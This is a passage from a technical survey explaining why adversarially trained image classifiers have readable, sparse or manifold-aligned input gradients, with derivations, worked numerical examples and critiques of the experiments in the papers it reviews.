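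*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation in natural images with those in the images that a model assigns to a class. The overlap rises with robust accuracy, but even for the most robust models it is only slightly above what random directions would give. This may be compatible with the readable gradients of robust models, because a gradient at a photograph describes the model's behaviour near that photograph, while the set of all images the model would classify as a dog extends far from any real image.

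### What changes along with robustness

Adversarial training simultaneously lowers accuracy on unaltered images, increases dependence on coarse structure, flattens the loss and moves the decision boundary farther from the inputs. Comparing a standard network with a robust one therefore does not show which of these changes makes the gradient readable. Zhang and Zhu's underfit network rules out lower accuracy as the whole explanation, and the curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues partly isolates the effect of lower curvature. Neither shows what happens when gradients become aligned and everything else stays the same. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) approaches that question by training for alignment directly.

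Much of this literature also measures alignment poorly. Tsipras, Kaur, Aggarwal and their colleagues judged it by looking at pictures, knowing which network had produced each one. Santurkar and Kaur selected their examples at random, which prevents researchers from choosing flattering ones but not from interpreting them generously. The habit persists in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), which finds eyes, noses and mouths in the gradients of robust face classifiers, but its illustration comes from a single run of one attack. A better score is hard to define because there is no single correct gradient to compare with. An image of a cat can become more like a dog in many ways, and a gradient that follows any one of them would count as aligned.

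## Mathematical results linking robust training to the gradient

Adversarial training minimises the loss at perturbed inputs. A short calculation shows that, for small perturbations, this amounts to penalising large input gradients, although the objective contains no gradient term. The calculation also predicts that the norm used in the threat model affects what the gradients look like. These results are exact for some simple models but are approximations or limits for deep networks.

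### The worst loss near an input

Let g be the gradient of the loss ℓ at an input x. If one ignores curvature, a small change δ gives

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ·g

The attacker wants to make δ·g as large as possible. With an ℓ∞ limit of ε, every pixel can move by ε independently, so the best choice moves each pixel according to the sign of its derivative. Pixel i then adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss, and all pixels together add ε‖g‖₁. With an ℓ2 limit, the best choice points along g and adds ε‖g‖₂. In general, the largest value of δ·g over a ball of radius ε is ε times the dual norm of g, which is how mathematicians define the dual norm. Hence

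max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ε · (dual norm of g)

For g = (0.6, −0.8) and ε = 0.1, an ℓ∞ attacker uses δ = (0.1, −0.1) and raises the loss by 0.14. An ℓ2 attacker uses (0.06, −0.08) and raises it by 0.10.

Adversarial training minimises the average of the left-hand side, so to first order it minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the size of the gradient. For an ℓ∞ attacker, this is an ℓ1 penalty, which favours sparse gradients. Among gradients of ℓ2 length 1 over the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, one concentrated on a single input has an ℓ1 norm of 1, while one spread evenly over all of them has an ℓ1 norm of about 55. The ℓ1 penalty also pushes small entries towards zero as strongly as large ones, so it can bring small entries nearly to zero, whereas the push from a squared ℓ2 penalty weakens as an entry shrinks.

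The penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, whereas a saliency map usually shows the gradient of a class score. With the cross-entropy loss, the loss gradient is −∇p/p, where p is the network's probability for the correct class. When p is close to 1 this is nearly −∇p, and Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, use this approximation to extend the penalty to the saliency map. But a network can also shrink the loss gradient at correctly classified inputs by scaling up all its scores, without moving the decision boundary. With two classes and a gap m between the correct score and the other one, the loss gradient is −∇m/(1 + eᵐ), and at m = 10 the denominator is about 22,000.

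In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) tested the approximation on CIFAR-10. They trained one convolutional architecture in several ways, including ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties on the loss gradient, training on one-step attacks and training on seven-step PGD attacks. At matching strengths, a gradient penalty and the corresponding adversarial training gave nearly the same accuracy, gradient size and vulnerability. Across the methods, the average gradient norm almost determined how vulnerable a network was. However, the attack size was only 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255, whereas 8/255 is usual for CIFAR-10.

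However, they also found that their networks' gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, even after PGD training, so the penalty works best on the images used in training. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties also produced almost identical networks, in which the average ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradient changed in proportion. If ℓ∞ training made gradients sparser, we would expect the ℓ1 norm to fall faster than the ℓ2 norm.

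### Where the approximation fails

The error of the linear approximation depends on curvature. Gong and colleagues note that if the gradient changes by at most λ times the distance moved, the approximation is wrong by at most λr²/2 for a perturbation of ℓ2 length r. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so the error can reach 1.5λ. For comparison, a network that guesses uniformly among ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of 2.3. Unless λ is well below 1, curvature can affect the loss about as much as the gradient does.

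The fast gradient sign method solves the linearised ℓ∞ problem exactly in a single step, so training with it is the most direct form of the first-order penalty. *Fast is better than free* (2020) describes a failure of this training called catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training data. In an example from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), the drop came around epoch 23, together with a sharp loss of local linearity. The network still resisted the one-step attack because its gradient no longer pointed towards the worst inputs nearby. The same paper reproduced the failure in a convolutional network with a single layer, where setting one filter to zero raised the agreement between gradients at nearby inputs from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

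So penalizing only the gradient at x is not enough at realistic values of ε. Training against a multi-step attack also penalizes curvature in the loss between x and the edge of the ε-ball. This is consistent with the flatter loss that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured after adversarial fine-tuning.

### One-layer models and sparse attributions

For a one-layer classifier the result needs no approximation. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the loss is φ(−y w·x) for some non-decreasing function φ, as in logistic regression. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation is −yε·sign(w) for every input, and the loss under attack is exactly

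φ(ε‖w‖₁ − y w·x)

*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses this formula to study which weights shrink. The ℓ1 norm is inside φ, and the logistic loss flattens for examples the model classifies by a wide margin, so the penalty fades for them, unlike an ordinary ℓ1 penalty on the weights.

Let the strength of a feature be the average of y·xᵢ over the data, after centring the feature. For convex φ, Chalasani and colleagues prove that one step of training changes a feature's non-zero weight, on average, by at most

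(average slope of φ) · (strength − ε)

A positive change means the weight grows away from zero, and the strength counts as negative if the weight has the wrong sign. If ε is 0.1, the weight of a feature with strength 0.04 shrinks on average. The further the strength is below ε, the faster the weight shrinks. Ordinary training has no such threshold, so many weak features can keep sizeable weights. The theorem describes a single step, not the final weights. It also assumes that the feature, or group of features, is independent of all the others once the label is known, which is not true of neighbouring pixels.

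Sparse weights lead to sparse attributions. In a one-layer model, integrated gradients divide the total change in output among the features in proportion to wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where x′ is the baseline. With w = (2, 0, 1), x = (1, 3, 2) and a baseline of zero, the products are 2, 0 and 2, so the first and third features each receive half of the change and the second receives none.

Chalasani and colleagues tested whether this holds for deep networks by comparing ℓ∞ adversarial training with an ordinary ℓ1 penalty on the weights. The table gives the increase in the Gini index of integrated gradients relative to a normally trained model. Accuracy on unaltered data fell by less than five percentage points in every case.

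| Data set | Model | Adversarial training | ℓ1 penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom (tabular) | logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Spambase (tabular) | logistic regression | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| MNIST | deep network | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Fashion-MNIST | deep network | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | deep network | 0.081 | 0.022 |

In logistic regression, the gradient is proportional to the weights, and the two methods do about equally well. In a deep network, sparse weights do not imply a sparse gradient, and only adversarial training acts on the gradient itself. Bhusal and colleagues recently confirmed the effect for plain gradients. The Gini index rose from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST. It rose only from 0.51 to 0.53 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where they trained with a small ε of 1/255.

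Chalasani and colleagues also prove that, for one-layer models with a convex loss, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty on unstable attributions. By completeness, integrated gradients of the loss taken from x to a perturbed input x′ add up to the increase in loss. For the worst perturbation they all have the same sign, so their ℓ1 norm equals that increase. The penalty is a proxy for stability because it measures the attribution of the change from x to x′, while a user cares how much the attribution relative to a fixed baseline differs between x and x′. The equivalence does not extend fully to deep networks. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made attributions more stable under input noise but less stable relative to changes in the network's output.

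### Alignment between the image and its gradient

Sparsity is only one aspect of a readable map. Etmann and colleagues asked why the gradient of a robust network resembles the input, and measured the resemblance by the *alignment*

α(x) = |x·∇f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

where the norm is ℓ2. This equals the length of x times the absolute cosine of the angle between x and the gradient. For a linear classifier without a bias, f(x) = w·x, the alignment is |f(x)| / ‖w‖, which is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. A linear classifier that is robust at x must therefore have a gradient that correlates with x. If x has length 20 and the boundary is 2 away, the cosine is 0.1, about five times what one would expect from a random direction in 3,072 dimensions.

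Alignment and distance can differ when there is a bias. With w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), both are 2. Adding a bias of −5 lowers the score from 10 to 5 and the distance from 2 to 1, but the alignment stays at 2. For the same reason, alignment depends on how images are represented. Subtracting a constant from every pixel and adjusting the bias to compensate changes the alignment but not the decisions or distances.

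ReLU networks without biases keep a version of the equality even though they are not linear. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its scores, and any function that scales in this way satisfies f(x) = x·∇f(x) wherever it has a gradient. For a network with biases, let s be the difference between the winning score and that of the nearest rival. Etmann and colleagues show that

s(x) = x·∇s(x) + β(x)

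where β collects the contributions of the biases and is constant within each linear region. Dividing by ‖∇s‖ gives

linearised distance ≤ |x·∇s| / ‖∇s‖ + |β| / ‖∇s‖

The linearised distance is the distance to the boundary under the linear approximation at x. A large distance requires a large alignment when the bias term is small, but the inequality permits robustness without alignment when the bias term is large. Replacing s with the winning score, as an ordinary saliency map does, adds another error term.

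To test this, Etmann and colleagues trained networks with double backpropagation, which penalizes the squared ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient, and varied the strength of the penalty. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven strengths. On both data sets the median alignment rose with the median distance to the boundary, although on MNIST it levelled off among the most robust networks. Across individual images, distance and alignment correlated strongly on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. Comparing median alignment would therefore rank the ImageNet classifiers correctly by robustness, but alignment cannot be used to identify the images on which a classifier is vulnerable.

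The bound helps to explain the difference. On ImageNet, alignment's share of its right-hand side grew from under 0.55 in the least robust network to almost 0.85 in the most robust one, so the penalty seems to have made the networks behave more like the linear model. On MNIST the share fell as robustness grew, and the alignment levelled off at about the point where the bias terms became important. Etmann and colleagues conclude that the strength of the link depends on how close the network is to a linear model near the image. They made every network robust by penalising the gradient, so their experiments do not show whether other training methods that increase robustness have the same effect.

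### Gradients as normals to the boundary

Wang and colleagues attribute readable gradients to smooth decision boundaries. They compare the gradient with the boundary's normal vector, and for a linear classifier the two point the same way. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the boundary computed from the linear formula at x may lie outside the region where that formula holds. The gradient at x may then not be normal to any part of the actual boundary.

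Suppose that near x the gradient changes by at most λ times the distance moved, and that x′ is the closest point on the boundary. The gradient at x′ is the normal there, so the gradient at x differs from it by at most

λ · ‖x − x′‖

This bound is small when curvature is low, but it grows with the distance to the decision boundary unless λ falls by at least the same factor. The argument therefore relies on low curvature, and it applies to robust networks because their training tends to lower curvature as well. Wang and colleagues also show that, in a one-layer ReLU network, randomized smoothing shrinks the difference between the gradients at x and x′ roughly in proportion to 1/σ.

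They then measured the ℓ2 distance between the gradient at an image and the gradient at the nearest adversarial example that several attacks could find. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet images, the distance was 8.48. It was 0.41 after ℓ2 training with ε = 3, and 2.25 and 1.61 after ℓ∞ training with ε = 4/255 and 8/255. These numbers probably overstate the improvement in direction. The gradients cannot have been scaled to unit length, because two unit vectors are at most 2 apart, and robust networks have shorter gradients, which also reduces the distance. Measuring the angle between the gradients would have separated the change in direction from the change in length.

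Wang and colleagues suggest that ℓ2 training did better because the ℓ2 norm is its own dual, whereas ℓ∞ training may control how the gradient changes in the ℓ1 norm, which they did not use in their measurement.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on the boundary

If one counts only right and wrong answers, there is also an exact description of adversarial training for nonlinear classifiers. An attacker succeeds on an input either because the classifier was already wrong or because it was right but the boundary is closer than ε. Hence

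error under attack = ordinary error + share of inputs classified correctly but closer than ε to the boundary

In *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021), Bungert, García Trillos and Murray write the last term as ε times a "nonlocal perimeter". As ε shrinks, this perimeter approaches the length of the decision boundary, weighted by how much data lies along it. Adversarial training thus favours short boundaries that avoid dense regions of data.

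The norm of the attack determines how to measure the length. If n is the boundary's normal vector, scaled to ℓ2 length 1, an ℓ∞ attacker can push inputs across the boundary from a Euclidean distance of up to ε‖n‖₁. In two dimensions, this distance is ε for a horizontal boundary and 1.41ε for a diagonal one. In 3,072 dimensions, it can reach 55ε. For an ℓ2 attacker, the distance is ε whatever the boundary's orientation.

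The same idea applies to a classifier whose continuous output f should be 0 for class 0 and 1 for class 1. Within distance ε of each input, f can rise by some maximum amount if the input is in class 0, or fall by some maximum amount if it is in class 1. The average of these maximum changes, divided by ε, is a *nonlocal total variation*. For very small ε, the maximum change at x is about ε times the dual norm of ∇f(x), so the total variation approaches the average of that norm. This is the first-order penalty applied to the output instead of the loss. Scaling up the network's scores would not reduce it, since that would increase ∇f.

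With the loss |f(x) − y| and outputs between 0 and 1, adversarial training is exactly ordinary training plus ε times this total variation. For a class-0 input, the loss is f itself, so the attacker increases the loss by the largest possible rise in f. With cross-entropy, the two objectives differ. Mathematicians are still studying the properties of the total variation. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (Bungert and Schmitt, 2026) characterises its subdifferential, a generalised derivative for functions with kinks.

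### A limit theorem for two-layer networks

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, brought this theory from abstract classifiers to neural networks trained on finite data. They consider networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU units,

f(x) = b₀ + Σ aᵢ · ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

and minimise, over n training examples,

average loss + ε · total variation + λ · ½ Σ (aᵢ² + ‖wᵢ‖²)

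The last term is weight decay. The theorem describes what happens as n and m grow while ε and λ shrink.

The lowest possible expected loss may belong to many functions, because the data may leave the label undecided in some places. Lunk and colleagues call any function that attains it a Bayes classifier. To see which one training selects, they subtract the lowest expected loss from the objective and divide by ε:

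(average loss − lowest expected loss)/ε + total variation + (λ/ε) · weight decay

As ε goes to zero, the first term grows without limit for any function whose expected loss is too high. Accuracy therefore comes first, and the other two terms choose among the Bayes classifiers. In the limit, the networks approach a Bayes classifier that minimises

average dual norm of ∇f(x) + α · C(f)

Here α is the limit of λ/ε. The complexity C(f), called the Barron semi-norm, is the smallest weight decay penalty among networks of any width that compute f. For ℓ∞ attacks, the first term is the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient. For a linear classifier, the sum reduces to ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, which resembles the elastic net, a standard method for obtaining sparse weights.

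The proof needs ε to shrink slowly enough that the errors from having finitely many examples and hidden units still vanish after division by ε. Specifically, log(n)^1.5/(ε√n) and 1/(ε√m) must go to zero. Weight decay must shrink at the same rate as ε, so that α is positive and finite. If it shrinks more slowly, it dominates the gradient penalty, and if it shrinks faster, the proof no longer works. One permitted choice is m = n and ε = λ = n^(−1/3), which makes log(n)^1.5/(ε√n) about 5.9 for 50,000 examples and still about 1.5 for a trillion. The conditions are sufficient and may not be necessary, but the theorem is no guide to data sets of realistic size.

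The theorem also makes strong assumptions about the data. The data must have positive density throughout the input space, whereas researchers usually suppose that natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface. Some function with finite C(f) must also attain the lowest expected loss. With cross-entropy, the best output at each input is the log-odds of the two labels, so at most one function qualifies and the gradient penalty does not affect which one is selected. With the loss |f(x) − y|, the best output is 1 wherever class 1 is more likely and 0 wherever class 0 is more likely. A continuous function can achieve this only if a zone where both labels are equally likely separates the two regions, so the theorem's selection effect depends on such zones. In practice ε is fixed, so training also trades off the loss against the penalty, and the first-order argument is the more relevant explanation.

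Finally, the theorem establishes that the functions converge along a subsequence and on average over the input space. It does not establish that the gradient at a given input becomes sparse, which is an inference from the ℓ1 norm in the limit. Lunk and colleagues ran a two-dimensional experiment in which labels were random inside a central square and 90% predictable outside it. Ordinary training produced a ragged boundary inside the square. Training against ℓ∞ attacks produced a much simpler boundary with stretches parallel to the axes, and training against ℓ2 attacks produced a roughly diagonal boundary. This looks like the predicted contrast, but for evenly spread data the ℓ1 penalty is the same for a diagonal line as for a staircase between the same endpoints, so it does not by itself explain the stretches parallel to the axes.

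### Experiments on sparsity

Lunk and colleagues also tested deep networks that the theorem does not cover. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several ℓ∞ budgets, using five random seeds for each, and analysed existing ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. On both data sets, larger budgets reduced the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient and increased the share of its entries below a fixed threshold. Even small budgets had a clear effect while keeping accuracy on unaltered images close to that of standard training. Results on CIFAR-10 hardly varied across seeds.

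The share of entries below a threshold also rises when a gradient merely shrinks, so it is weak evidence of sparsity. *Hoyer sparsity* avoids this problem. For a vector v with d entries it is

(√d − ‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂) / (√d − 1)

The Hoyer sparsity of a vector v equals 1 if only one entry differs from zero and 0 if all entries have the same magnitude, and multiplying v by a constant does not change it. Hoyer sparsity also rose with the ℓ∞ budget on both data sets. This is hard to reconcile with the proportional ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reported, because a constant ratio between the norms implies constant Hoyer sparsity. The discrepancy may arise because they averaged each norm over all images, which gives images with large gradients the most influence.

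The best evidence that gradient sparsity depends on the attack norm comes from Lunk and colleagues, who trained ResNet-18 networks against ℓ2 attacks. Robust accuracy and the ℓ1 norm of the gradient both changed, but Hoyer sparsity did not rise and even fell somewhat at larger attack budgets. Stronger weight decay without adversarial training had little effect on sparsity. Robust training therefore does not by itself make gradients sparse.

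The ImageNet gradients were sparse in the sense that most entries were extremely small, but very few were exactly zero. In two-layer networks trained to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, which match the theorem's architecture, Hoyer sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after training with the total variation penalty. Adversarial training and the penalty both increased sparsity, as predicted, but only to about the level of random noise, since a vector of 3,072 independent Gaussian numbers scores about 0.21. The experiment used cross-entropy, so the similar results of these two methods suggest that they behave alike even where they are not mathematically equivalent.

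### How the threat model shapes the map

The attacker's norm determines the gradient penalty, so how a saliency map looks depends partly on the threat model used in training. If one network resists ℓ∞ attacks and another resists ℓ2 attacks, their maps can differ in sparsity even when both networks are robust to perturbations of similar visibility. A sparser map therefore does not show that a network is more robust.

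Gong and colleagues use this dependence to shape the gradient. They divide the image into patches and limit the ℓ2 length of the perturbation within each patch. The resulting penalty sums the ℓ2 lengths of the gradient over the patches, so it pushes whole patches towards zero and favours connected maps. In another version, they weight the pixels so that the penalty steers the gradient towards the places where human experts looked. Both methods change the network rather than how the map is drawn, so the map still shows the network's real gradient. But because the second version trains the gradient to follow the experts' gaze, a resemblance between the two is not independent evidence that the network reasons as the experts do.

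Sparsity also leaves much of the original observation unexplained. Santurkar and colleagues generated recognisable images with networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, which do not favour sparse gradients. Shuffling the entries of a gradient does not change its ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm, so neither penalty alone can explain why the large entries trace the outline of a dog.

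## Tests of whether robust gradients follow the structure of the data

A penalty on the size of the gradient treats every pixel alike, so any explanation of why the gradient's large entries trace an object has to involve the data. Most explanations start from the *data manifold*, a low-dimensional surface near which natural images supposedly lie. Most small changes to an image, including almost all random noise, lead away from this surface. If robust training removed a network's sensitivity to these off-manifold directions, the remaining gradient would point along the surface, towards other natural images.

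### Two older accounts

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to patterns that predict the label but that people do not notice. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and *non-robust* if a small perturbation can destroy or reverse that correlation. To show that such features exist, they chose a wrong class for each CIFAR-10 training image, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, this training set looks mislabelled. A new network trained on it still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the wrong classes were random, and 43.7% when all images of a true class received the same wrong label, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations therefore contained patterns that also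 occur in ordinary images of the class, although *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that these patterns are really useful features.

On this account, the noisy gradient of a standard network may be faithful, because it shows features that the network uses and people cannot see. In a simple model of how robust training changes the gradient, two classes have Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The best classifier is linear, with gradient Σ⁻¹μ. If μ = (1, 0.2) and the variances are 1 and 0.01, the second coordinate predicts the class better than the first, but a change of 0.2 is enough to make it uninformative. The gradient is (1, 20), about 76 degrees away from the line that joins the class means. Ilyas and colleagues prove that ℓ2 robust training leaves μ unchanged but blends Σ with the identity matrix. At one moderate setting of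 their formula, the gradient becomes (0.84, 1.46), and the angle falls to 49 degrees.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that the decision boundary moves very close to the data manifold early in training, then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. The shortest way across the boundary is perpendicular to the manifold, so an adversarial perturbation looks like noise rather than the target class. Adversarial training deepens the dimples. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies 1 unit from an image in the best off-manifold direction and 6 units away in the best direction along the manifold. The gradient then makes an angle of about 80 degrees with the manifold. If training increases the off-manifold distance to 6 units without changing the other distance, the angle falls to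 45 degrees, and following the gradient begins to change the image in meaningful ways.

To test the picture, Shamir and colleagues estimated the manifold with an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. Changing those numbers slightly gives the directions along the manifold. Attacks restricted to these directions had to move an image 6.2 times as far as unrestricted attacks on CIFAR-10, 5.7 times as far on ImageNet and 3.6 times as far on MNIST. Attacks restricted to off-manifold directions had to move it only 1%, 2% and 3% farther than unrestricted attacks, respectively.

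These results show that the boundary is close in off-manifold directions, but they are weak evidence that networks are especially sensitive in those directions. On CIFAR-10, the manifold had 128 dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional space, so a random vector has about 4% of its squared length along the manifold. The measured lengths imply about 3% for the adversarial perturbations. On MNIST and ImageNet, the perturbations had a larger share along the manifold than random vectors would have. The perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the manifold mainly because almost every direction is. Shamir and colleagues also used standard networks for their experiments on photographs and digits, and showed the deeper dimples only in a three-dimensional toy example.

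According to Ilyas and colleagues, robust training makes the network rely on different features. Shamir and colleagues instead expect the boundary to stay almost the same, except for deeper dimples that change the gradient at each image.

### Off-manifold robustness and on-manifold gradients

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju made the geometric idea precise and tested it on robust networks. At an image x on the manifold, the *tangent space* is the flat surface that best matches the manifold near x. Any noise vector u splits into a part u_on within the tangent space and a part u_off perpendicular to it. A model f is off-manifold robust to degree ρ if

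average of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ≤ ρ · average of (f(x + u) − f(x))²

With a small ρ, the off-manifold part of the noise causes little of the change in the output. The gradient splits in the same way, and it is aligned with the manifold to degree ρ if

‖∇f_off‖² ≤ ρ · ‖∇f‖²

For Gaussian noise, the two properties become equivalent, with the same ρ, as the noise shrinks to zero. A small noise vector u changes the output by about ∇f·u. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the average of (∇f·u)² is σ²‖∇f‖². With only the off-manifold part of the noise, the average is σ²‖∇f_off‖². Dividing one by the other cancels σ² and leaves the ratio in the second definition.

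For example, suppose the manifold runs along the first axis and the gradient is (3, 4). Then ρ is 16/25 = 0.64. If training changes the gradient to (3, 1), ρ falls to 0.1. For a random gradient on CIFAR-10, with a 128-dimensional manifold, ρ would be about 0.96.

The theorem only restates gradient alignment as a kind of robustness, so it does not explain why robust networks have aligned gradients. The restatement is useful because that kind of robustness can be measured by adding noise to images. This robustness is relative, so a gradient of (300, 100) is as well aligned as (3, 1), although the output changes a hundred times as fast. For larger noise, the equivalence needs further assumptions about the manifold's curvature.

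### Signal and distractor

A gradient that lies along the data manifold could still highlight irrelevant pixels. Changing the grass behind a dog into sand gives another natural image, but the grass should not affect a classifier that separates dogs from cats. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a *signal* and a *distractor*. The distractor consists of pixels whose distribution is the same for every class, such as the background when cats and dogs appear in the same places. The signal is the smallest set of pixels whose removal leaves only the distractor.

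They then consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible one for someone who knows the exact distribution of images in every class. By Bayes' rule, for equally common classes, its gradient for class i is

∇log p(i | x) = ∇log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) · ∇log p(x | j)

The first term on the right is the direction in which x becomes a more probable image of class i. The second is the average of these directions over all classes, weighted by the classifier's probabilities. Suppose the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1. If a background pixel has a derivative of 0.3 for both classes, the right-hand side for "cat" is 0.3 − (0.9 · 0.3 + 0.1 · 0.3) = 0 at that pixel. If a pixel in the ear has derivatives of 0.5 for "cat" and −0.5 for "dog", the right-hand side is 0.5 − (0.9 · 0.5 − 0.1 · 0.5) = 0.1. The derivatives cancel in the background but not in the ear, so the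 gradient lies on what Srinivas and colleagues call the signal manifold.

The cancellation requires a slightly stronger condition than their definition of a distractor. Two pixels can each be independent of the label while their combination determines it, for instance if the pixels match in cats and are opposite in dogs. One of the two pixels could then count as a distractor under the definition, although the optimal classifier depends on both. The theorem holds if the distractor adds no information about the label once the signal is known.

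Many data sets have no useful division of this kind. In MNIST, the whole digit is signal and the background is blank. In data sets with many varied classes, the background often predicts the label. Srinivas and colleagues accept that in such cases even the optimal classifier's gradient would not pick out an object. The claim that gradients look right to people exactly when they lie on the signal manifold is a hypothesis that the theorem does not establish.

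### Why a penalty would remove the off-manifold part

Adversarial training and gradient penalties make no distinction between directions on and off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues argue that they affect the two differently because of the classification loss. The two parts of the gradient are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem a penalty of strength λ splits into two terms:

loss + λ‖∇f_on‖² + λ‖∇f_off‖²

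The training images lie on the manifold, where the model must change its output to tell the classes apart, so shrinking ∇f_on increases the loss. Shrinking ∇f_off does not, because the loss does not depend on the output away from the manifold.

A linear model gives an exact example. Let the inputs be (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with labels 1 and −1, and let the model be w·x with a squared-error loss. The loss is (w₁ − 1)², which doesn't depend on w₂, so ordinary gradient descent leaves w₂ at its random starting value. That value is the off-manifold part of the model's input gradient. Adding a penalty λ‖w‖², however weak, makes the best w₂ zero. The best w₁ becomes 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.91 for λ = 0.1 and 0.2 for λ = 4. A mild penalty therefore removes the off-manifold part and only slightly reduces w₁, while a strong one also greatly reduces w₁, the slope that separates the classes.

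This argument predicts that robustness reduces accuracy only once it extends to directions along the manifold. The argument is informal for deep networks because it assumes that training can adjust the two parts independently. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that it is inexact when the signal manifold differs from the data manifold, and that they have not rigorously proved that robust training produces off-manifold robustness.

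### The rise and fall of alignment

To test the prediction, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including gradient penalties, randomized smoothing and ℓ2 adversarial training, each at many strengths and with ten random seeds. They used an autoencoder with 128 dimensions to get the tangent space at each image. They then added random noise of a fixed size, either within the tangent space or perpendicular to it, and measured how much the network's output changed.

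Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to noise along the manifold. As training became stronger, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell steadily, while sensitivity to noise along the manifold stayed about the same. Beyond a certain training strength, sensitivity to noise along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The pattern was the same for each training method, as expected from the argument about penalties.

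They also measured how natural the gradients looked. Ideally, they would have compared them with the gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier, but nobody has that classifier for photographs, so they used the *score*, ∇log p(x | y), the direction in which an image becomes more probable. They estimated it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. If D(x, σ) is the model's denoised version of x at noise level σ, the estimated score is (D(x, σ) − x)/σ². They compared the score with each network's gradient using LPIPS, which measures visual similarity by comparing how AlexNet, an older image classifier, responds to two pictures.

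On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose with the strength of robust training, peaked and then declined. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Accuracy | Sensitivity to noise | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak robustness | high | high off the manifold | noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | high | low off the manifold, higher along it | similar to the score |
| excessive robustness | low | low in both | less similar to the score |

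Among existing ImageNet networks, the similarity rose with robustness. The researchers had to train excessively robust networks themselves to find a decline, using ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

Because the curve rises and then falls, alignment cannot be used to measure robustness. Of two networks, the one with the better-aligned gradient may be the less robust. A network whose gradient is moderately similar to the score could be on either side of the peak, and so could be accurate and fragile or inaccurate and very insensitive. Accuracy on unaltered images would help to show which side it is on, but one would still need to know the height and position of the peak for that data set and training method. The decline after the peak agrees with the bird-locating experiment of Aggarwal and colleagues, in which the network trained with the smallest perturbations did best.

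The linear example does not explain the decline, because an excessive penalty in that example shortens the gradient without changing its direction. A picture of the gradient would look the same. In a real network, a strong penalty may first remove the finer differences between classes and leave only coarse ones, but the experiments do not test this.

Srinivas and colleagues also tested the division into signal and distractor by placing a letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit and adding noise to either the letter or the digit. Both the standard and the adversarially trained networks were less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, but the effect was much stronger in the adversarially trained network. This supports the idea that robust training makes networks less sensitive to irrelevant parts of an image, though a letter that is always the same is an easy distractor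 to ignore.

The measurements have several weaknesses. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that their score is only a proxy. By their theorem, the optimal classifier's gradient omits the distractor, but the score includes it, so it can give a high score to a gradient that traces the background. They chose the diffusion model's noise level by how good the score looked, though before running the comparisons. They also measured on- and off-manifold sensitivity with random noise, which is a much weaker test than an attack.

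The autoencoder determines which directions count as off-manifold. With 128 dimensions, it keeps those in which images vary most and discards the rest. The non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues predict the labels of real images, so they must vary between real images and in that sense lie on the data manifold. But they may vary so little that an autoencoder discards them, like the second coordinate in the Gaussian example. The fall in "off-manifold" sensitivity could therefore mean that the network ignores directions in which images never vary, or that it no longer uses faint but predictive patterns, which would reduce its accuracy somewhat.

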